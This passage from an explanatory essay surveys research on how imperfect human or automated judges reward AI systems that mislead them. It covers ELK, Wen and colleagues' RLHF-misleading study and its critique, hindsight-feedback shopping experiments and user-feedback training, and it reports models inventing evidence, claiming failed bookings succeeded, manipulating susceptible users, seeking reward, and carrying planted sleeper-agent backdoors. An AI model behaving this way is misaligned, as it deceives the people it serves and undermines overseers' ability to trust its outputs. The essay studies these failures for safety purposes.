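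They also assume that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, which leaves out systems that describe their own results. Coding agents do this, as in the long lists of accomplishments that Greenblatt complained about. A system that can report on its own work has another way to look good, so the model is probably too optimistic in this respect.

### When feedback cannot reveal the true reward

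Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it treats the judge as seeing everything. Lang and colleagues therefore calculated how much a system could learn from unlimited comparisons if it were given an exact description of what the judge saw and believed.

Sometimes two different sets of values produce exactly the same feedback. Feedback depends only on averages over the histories that the judge thinks possible. If a change to $G$ averages out to zero for every observation, no comparison will reveal it. When the beliefs are written as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, these undetectable changes form its kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$. Many of them are impossible for another reason, which is that the value of a history has to be a sum of rewards for the separate states the system passes through. Let $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ be the set of all values that are sums of this kind. Feedback then determines $G$,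 up to an added constant, exactly when

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma = \{0\}$$

The true values can be recovered only if every change to the rewards that would alter those values would also alter some judgement.

The CUDA example doesn't meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discarded error messages, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. Suppose the judge thinks they are equally likely and values each at 5. The feedback would be the same if success were worth 25 with the messages discarded and −15 with them kept. A system that learned the second pair of values would have a strong reason to discard error messages, and more comparisons of the same kind would never correct it.

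The NumPy example meets the condition. Even with a partial view, the judge provides enough information to work out the true values, but ordinary RLHF infers the wrong values from it. Whether a partial view loses this information depends on which histories look alike to the judge and how their values are related.

Lang and colleagues then tried a version of RLHF that takes the judge's beliefs into account, using two settings of each example. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and the new version found the best behaviour in three. It failed in the fourth, a CUDA case where feedback couldn't determine the values. It succeeded in another such CUDA case, which Lang and colleagues attributed to luck.

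The method would be hard to use outside such small examples. Developers would need to know how likely the judge thinks every possible history is, but a realistic history contains too much for anyone to have such beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. They also prove that if the values can be recovered at all, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. If the values can't be recovered, allowing for the judge's beliefs may make the AI's behaviour worse. In one example, some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

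Developers could instead give the judge better information. They could combine a few laborious inspections of everything with many easier partial ones, or have the judge ask the system what happened.

### Asking the system what happened

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, examines the last of these ideas. In its main example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and people watch through a camera. Part of the AI is a predictor trained to forecast what the camera will show after any series of actions. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. A good predictor may well represent the theft internally, because the theft affects what happens later, but the video it forecasts would still show a diamond.

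The developers want a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that people have labelled. This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true, or a human simulator, which infers what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

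| What happened | Label used in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place, and judges see it | In place | Right | Right |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Right | Right |
| A thief leaves a photograph, which fools the people who write the labels | In place | Marked wrong | Marked right |
| A thief leaves a photograph, and a costly inspection exposes it | Stolen | Right | Wrong |

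The two reporters score the same wherever the judges are right. Where the judges are wrong and the labels contain the same mistake, the truthful reporter scores worse, so collecting more labels of these kinds can't favour it. Only the labels in the last row favour the truthful reporter, and they must come from someone better informed than the person the other reporter simulates. Even then, training might produce a reporter that predicts what the inspectors would believe, which would be wrong about anything that also fools them.

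This doesn't show that training will produce the simulator. When both reporters fit the labels equally well, the result depends on which is easier for the network to learn, much as CoinRun agents could have learned to seek either the coin or the end of the level. The truthful reporter might be easier, because the predictor already represents the facts and simulating a person takes extra work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried about a predictor whose internal picture of the world was so unlike a human one that translating it would be harder than simulating a person. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so for each proposal they looked for a way training could still produce the simulator, even if that outcome was unlikely.

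The argument also assumes that the system has the relevant knowledge. If the system makes an ordinary mistake and nothing inside it represents that mistake, even a perfect translator will not report it. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved for mistakes that the system does represent.

### Why varied training may favour pleasing the judge

More varied training helped in CoinRun, where the reward was right. With fallible judges, variety may also have a drawback.

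In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They verified it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking (working out what earns reward and doing that).

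A much cruder calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model is trained for 1,000 rounds, divided equally among several kinds of task. The model uses each habit in proportion to its weight, and each round adds 1% to the weight of any habit that earned reward. A trick that works on one kind of task gains weight only in the rounds on that kind, while a strategy that works on every kind gains weight in all 1,000.

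In this example, the general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each trick. With two kinds of task, each trick's weight grows 145-fold and the general strategy's grows about 21,000-fold, so the general strategy ends up with about a seventh of the weight of a trick. With ten kinds of task, each trick's weight grows for only 100 rounds and increases 2.7-fold. The general strategy's weight again grows about 21,000-fold, ending up at nearly eight times the weight of a trick.

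*Physics of RL* is a blog post that describes a similar trade-off in its own toy model. More varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is rarer at the start. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

Both calculations assume that the general strategy reliably earns reward wherever the model tries it. Working out what a grader wants may take effort, and a model that learns each task quickly gains less from doing so. Following instructions carefully is a harmless general strategy that also earns reward on most tasks, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when judges make mistakes, because satisfying the judge then requires different behaviour from doing the work well. Varied tasks can therefore remove an accidental goal such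 as running to the right, but they can strengthen the habit of satisfying the grader if the same grader, with the same blind spots, scores all of them. Using several graders would help to the extent that they make different mistakes.

There is some evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Using synthetic documents, they taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more inclined to do what the grader favored. LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. So the growth may depend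 on the model or on how its developers train it. Both studies compare earlier and later stages of training, so they provide evidence about whether reward-seeking grows but not about whether varied tasks cause it.

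## Experiments on how often people approve wrong answers

Researchers can measure how often people approve wrong answers by having them judge a set of answers and checking the same answers with a more laborious method. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with small language models before and after RLHF. After training, the judges accepted a much larger share of the wrong answers, though the models were hardly more accurate. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and a year later the conference's blog track published a critique by three researchers who had found serious faults in the training code.

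### A reading test and a programming test

The reading test used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model picked one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator who could see the passage and the argument then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. At an ordinary reading speed, three minutes is enough to read about a fifth of the passage. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answers.

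The programming experiment used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could write their own tests and run the program on them. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests APPS provides for the problem, an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues tried to choose capable evaluators and motivate them to judge accurately. For the reading test, they hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial round. For the programming test, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10, dropping those who were careless or seemed to be using ChatGPT. They paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and up to $9 for a correct verdict on a program.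 The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used three automatic rewards instead. For the reading test, they trained one reward model on earlier human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For the programming test, they didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded every program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward agreed with the evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. The correlation between the evaluators' verdicts and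 ground truth was 0.49.

### Wrong answers before and after training

| | Reading, reward from earlier verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

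The model's accuracy barely changed in any of the three experiments. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. After the model was trained on the earlier verdicts, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of its answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in the programming one, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. Laziness can't explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes on both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. With only ten programmers, though, the increase in their individual error rates was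 barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. In one case, its argument began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments consistently supported a single answer and cited evidence, some of it invented. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

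The programmers often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs were also harder to follow, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. The programmers therefore relied more on their tests, and some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a programmer had written. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. On one problem, the programmers approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%.

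Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, but it may not have needed to. Training rewarded programs that passed easy tests, and the evaluators, short of time, also wrote easy tests. Any program that works on simple inputs and fails on complicated ones would do well on both sets of tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with ground truth as the reward and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, and the false approval rate rose much less than before. In the reading test, evaluators often marked themselves unsure, because this training had rewarded right answers without improving the arguments. The imperfect rewards, more than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seem to have made the errors convincing.

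### A probe that caught planted flaws

If people can't see an error in the output, a detector might find some sign of it inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic built such a detector, called a probe, to catch a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. They recorded the model's internal activity for the answers "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, then scored new outputs by how much the activity resembled that for "no" rather than "yes". The probe rated a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

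Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model.

One likely reason is that the trigger switches the sleeper agent from one mode to another, so its internal activity can differ whenever it writes flawed code. Wen and colleagues' model had no such switch. It may have produced right and wrong programs in much the same way, with no internal marker of which were wrong. The experiment doesn't prove this, since a better probe might have found a difference, but it counts against assuming that a detector tested on planted deception will also find errors that nobody planted.

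### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had meant to build on the reading experiment. They ran the original code with the Chatbot Arena reward and, as in the original experiment, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even before RLHF, the model supplied with the code chose B for 88.5% of questions.

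The cause seemed to be a length limit in the code, which cut the passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o rated the shortened passage insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These figures are one model's estimate, but GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when given the full passage.

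The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so it had almost no way to prefer a right answer to an equally plausible wrong one. The model in training usually couldn't work out the right answer and would have gained little reward from doing so, but it could still get a higher reward by arguing better. In Lang and colleagues' mathematical model, this corresponds to a judge whose observation contains almost no information about what it is supposed to judge.

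Chandna and colleagues fixed one of the three settings, the reading test with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (a curve in their appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70%), whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so in this setting a higher reward went with better answers.

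Chandna and colleagues then took the story away again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have made a difference, although their summary blames the hacking entirely on the missing text. They had little computing time and didn't test which change mattered. Either way, the original result looks fragile. The new prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation occurs in the story, which would make invented quotations less effective.

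The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions (or 35%, elsewhere in the critique) and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this training, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect.

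### The reply, and what remains of the result

In a reply published with the longer version of Chandna and colleagues' critique, Wen and colleagues wrote that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because the experiment was about what flawed supervision does to a model. They said they had never asked the model to deceive the evaluators or rewarded it for doing so. They argued that a reward model without the article was a stand-in for rushed judges, who can't check a long article either. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off text, and that companies without the computing power of the leading developers may still do so.

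A reward model with too little information can reasonably represent a hurried judge, but the one in this experiment never had the passage, which the evaluators had for three minutes. The paper also presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, though few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it mostly can't answer. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text doesn't draw attention to this, and Chandna and colleagues found no mention of the shortened passages.

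The human evaluation results hold regardless of how the training went wrong. Evaluators with relevant skills and a financial incentive to be accurate accepted 65% to 70% of the trained reading models' errors and nearly half of the wrong programs. Two models can be about equally accurate and still differ greatly in how many of their errors people catch. Someone comparing the two models by approval alone would have chosen the trained one and believed it was more accurate.

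The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The programming experiment is now the better evidence for that claim, because its reward did depend partly on correctness and its known faults were smaller. But it had only ten evaluators, and the researchers wrote the reward themselves instead of learning it from ratings. Separate evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), where RLHF raised both the share of top ratings and the frequency of misleading language.

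Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators rather than a product's users provide the ratings. They didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are.

A rough calculation combining results from different models illustrates why a gain in accuracy doesn't determine how many errors evaluators accept. Before training, the original model got about 48 questions in 100 wrong, and at a false approval rate of 46.7% evaluators would accept about 22 of those errors. After the faulty training it got about 50 wrong, and at 70.2% they would accept about 35. The repaired model gets only 28 wrong. If those errors were as convincing as the original model's errors after the faulty training, evaluators would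 accept about 20 of them, almost as many as before any training, even though accuracy had risen by more than 20 points. If they were only as convincing as the untrained model's errors, evaluators would accept about 13.

### Judges of stronger models

Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model from January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked high-school graduates to judge its answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants had studied the subjects, but most couldn't have solved the problems. Each saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

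People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones and 60.4% of the right ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Another group also read an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a second model, and accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers and 74.0% of the right ones. When the explanation gave arguments on both sides, people accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers. Each group had 25 people and gave only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so differences of this size in how often they accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

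Palod and colleagues conclude that R1's written reasoning makes people accept its answers whether they are right or wrong, but their figures are more favourable to the reasoning than that. People who read it accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, almost the same share as people who saw no explanation, and 75.0% of the right ones. Reading it seems to have helped them recognise right answers but not reject wrong ones. However, people's feeling of having understood was a poor guide to whether they had judged correctly. When they rated the reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their verdicts were correct.

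These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers, but people also accept errors that they could have caught. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what they call cognitive surrender, which is accepting an AI's answer uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The experimenters planted errors in some of the AI's answers. Across all 1,372 participants, people accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*.

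Lack of effort explains part of this. In one of the experiments, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rejection of faulty advice rose from 20% to 42% under these conditions. Wen and colleagues' evaluators already had a bonus, so lack of motivation is a weaker explanation for their mistakes. Immediate feedback is harder to provide than a bonus because it requires someone who already knows the right answer, and there is usually no such person when the work is new and difficult.

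Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more expert judges would have done better. An older experiment with radiologists suggests that expertise helps but isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The system was simulated and its errors were planted, so these figures don't show how often radiologists would err with a real product. Experts may also disagree with each other when judging research-level work. When several mathematicians graded the same AI-written attempts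 at research-level proofs for *IMProofBench* (2025), they gave exactly the same grade for progress only 56.2% of the time.

### How judges repair and excuse errors

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) is a very small study of how people reason when they judge AI answers. Three evaluators rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the French chatbot Le Chat, and explained their ratings. Two analysts then compared the explanations with the answers. All five were academics on the research team, and the study doesn't report error rates, so it is better evidence of how people come to approve wrong answers than of how often they do.

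When an answer was fluent and well organised, the evaluators tended to fill in its gaps, resolve its contradictions themselves and take speculation for reasonable elaboration. Chatbots that didn't have the information often offered a related event or a general procedure instead of answering, and the evaluators rarely marked them down. The evaluators also rewarded length and large numbers of references, often without checking whether the references were relevant. One evaluator criticised a clear and complete answer for being too brief.

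The rating forms did little to prevent this. The first form asked separately about correctness, depth, consistency, bias and other qualities, but the evaluators mixed these up and seemed to score their overall impression. They also disagreed with each other. When DeepSeek planned a train journey to a meeting, one evaluator gave the answer the lowest score for relevance because it lacked a timetable. Another made a similar complaint but gave it a middling score, and the third gave it the highest score without comment. The evaluators did share a preference for long answers with many references, so training on ratings like these would still favour such answers.

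In the last round, the researchers asked about things that didn't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI in education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed the changes that UNESCO had supposedly made. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction, although they knew what the experiment was for and the form for that round asked them specifically to look for errors.

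## Studies of harm that appears only after a delay

Even an expert with unlimited time can't see consequences that haven't happened yet. A customer who rates a shop's chatbot before the television it recommended arrives is predicting how good the television will be. A model trained on such ratings can raise them by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic about the advice. Training rewards both, and making people optimistic is easier when the truth is unwelcome.

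*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps to collect hindsight feedback, meaning ratings given after the consequences are known. The study used simulated consequences because waiting for real ones is slow and can be dangerous.

### Foresight and hindsight

Let $s$ be the true state of the world when a conversation ends, such as which televisions have a certain feature. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind at that point, including whatever the chatbot has led them to believe. $EU(s,z)$ is the expected value of what follows if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts on $z$. The foresight value averages this over the user's own beliefs $b$:

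$$\overrightarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The hindsight value averages the same quantity over the beliefs $P$ of a simulator that has its own information $w$:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(\cdot\mid w)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The chatbot's words affect both the foresight value and the hindsight value by changing what the user does. They also affect the foresight value by changing how well the user expects that action to turn out, but they don't affect the hindsight value in this way, provided the simulator never sees the conversation.

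An imperfect simulator can therefore still help. Suppose a customer needs an 8K picture, which the television on offer lacks, and a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, buying looks worth $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0, so the lie gets the higher immediate rating. With a simulator that gets the feature wrong one time in five, the purchase is rated $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ on average, so the truth gets the higher hindsight rating. In this example, that holds as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

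Consistent errors are a bigger problem. If the simulator always treats one brand as having a feature it lacks, the chatbot can't make that error worse by talking, but it can earn reward by steering customers to that brand.

The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers $N$ steps, the error in comparing two courses of action is at most $\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step and $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The error shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, but slowly for people who care about the distant future. With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-year simulation could miss up to 88% of the largest possible difference between two courses of action, and a five-year simulation up to 54%.

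### Shopping advice with simulated consequences

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer had to ask about the features. Two similar experiments covered restaurants and online courses. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the customer, chose what to buy, picked the better of two conversations and simulated the outcomes.

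Liang and colleagues scored the result separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needed 8K and paid $1,860 for a set when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true score fell to −0.71. No customer can score below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the true score was +0.18. When the small chatbot model also served as the simulator, its forecasts were less accurate, but the true score still reached +0.12. Both true scores are large improvements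 on −0.71, though a customer who never bought anything would have scored 0. The restaurant and course experiments followed the same pattern.

In most of these runs, the customer learned about the product they had bought but not about the alternatives. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight feedback said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought that model, and it did have adjustable racks. The feedback didn't reflect the $180 overpayment, so training couldn't correct the error.

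Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two of the trained chatbots. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
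| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a company that compared them by those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

Nobody in this study spent their own money, though, and the typical participant finished in under five minutes. The delay was only the time it took to move to the next screen. A second study supports using a model in place of raters during training. The model's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested, but ten is a small sample. A model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in nine.

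Simulated customers also can't reveal a kind of harm that the simulator doesn't represent. In this study, the consequence came from a table the experimenters had written. Unless the simulator already predicts such harm, a simulated customer won't slowly lose a skill, come to depend on the chatbot or fall ill from something that nobody yet knows is dangerous.

### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train models on ratings from a product's users, such as thumbs-up clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users and a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training.

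In one setting, the model tried to make a booking and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it lower for mentioning the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Users would find out about the failure only after giving their rating. In another setting, simulated users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the dangers.

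Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs or lose their temper. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, and gave the model notes on each user's character. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and ordinary advice to everyone else. In one comparison, two users with the same name described the same outbursts at work and at home. The model gave sensible advice to the user whose notes suggested independence, but told the user whose notes suggested gullibility that the staff and family were to blame.

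Harm to a small group is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 users would include none of them about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$). The model also scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder to detect. Hu and colleagues' warning about penalising only the cheating that a monitor can see also applies here.

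It is unclear how much of this counts as deliberate. When the researchers gave the trained models a private space for reasoning, some of the text was consistent with a strategy to manipulate the user. More often, the reasoning was distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded.

The experiment's users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to give feedback that a model could exploit. The character notes also made susceptible users easy to recognise, though the model sometimes had slightly more trouble when the clues were subtler. The results therefore don't show how often a model in a real product would learn this behaviour, but they show that a model can get good average ratings while seriously harming a few people.

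### Ratings days, weeks and a year later

Developers could avoid simulation by asking real users again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks for a rating after a chatbot conversation. It asks again when the user opens an email on a similar topic, which might mean they have acted on the advice. Over two weeks, eight people gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust went down in 32 cases and up in 8.

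One participant relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and passed it on with complete confidence to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that the policy no longer existed. The first rating couldn't have reflected the error, and the second did only because somebody checked.

The study had eight participants, so it is more a trial of the method than a finding about people. The fall in trust was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.045$), and trust was one of five qualities tested. Nobody has yet trained a model on these ratings, and 44 hours is too short for most effects on health or careers to appear.

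Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less like a friend. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the friendlier versions left people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship. They had no measurable benefit or harm to people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically train on overestimate how much people will approve of friendly behaviour in the long run.

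*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those whose AI affirmed their views consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral AI. They spent no less time with other people, but were slightly less satisfied with their social lives away from the AI (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants preferred the affirming AI to a neutral one and a challenging one. A rating of the conversation would favour the affirming AI and miss its effect on how people feel about their friends and family.

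Other results are neutral or positive. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which about three-quarters of people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, they were neither better nor worse off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies. The researchers had added a filter for harmful advice, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Chatbots designed for a particular problem can do better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found that one month after a single session, distress had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group. The difference had been larger after one week.

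These trials lasted a month or less. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. People who were using it more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But this wasn't an experiment, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. Heavy use at the first survey was linked to lower well-being a year later only indirectly, through use at the second survey, so unhappy or isolated people may simply have turned to the chatbots more.

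The evidence that ratings and later effects can diverge is fairly good, and the effects measured so far are mostly small. No randomised trial here lasted nearly as long as the years it takes for a career, a relationship or a chronic illness to develop.

### Fifty years of leaded petrol

From 1922, companies added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. Drivers could tell at once that it worked, but the lead did harm over decades.

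Some of the harm from lead in gasoline was obvious early on. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, describes an outbreak of poisoning in the 1920s among workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. Of those affected, 80% had convulsions and five died. Production stopped briefly, then resumed.

The effect of small doses on everyone else was much harder to see. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, which quotes the speech, reports that a federal hearing the following month decided the additive's future. Use of the additive peaked in the 1970s and 1980s. By then, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*,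 the lead in airborne particles had risen to at least 100 times its natural level. Nearly everyone was breathing it, so researchers had few unexposed people for comparison.

The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline in February 1972, fifty years after the additive was introduced. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recalls that even then, few published studies supported the proposal and few scientists would back it in public. The agency relied on tests showing that lead disrupted production of heme, a component of red blood cells, particularly above 40 micrograms per decilitre of blood. It treated this as an early sign of the nerve damage already known at higher levels, and argued that the law didn't require irrefutable proof. Researchers now know that no level of lead is safe, and that lead lowers children's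 IQ and contributes to heart disease and strokes in adults.

The case resembles AI in the gap between what users can judge and what happens to them later. It also shows the limits of simulated hindsight, because a simulation based on what most experts accepted in 1925 would have included the convulsions but probably not the damage to children's IQ.

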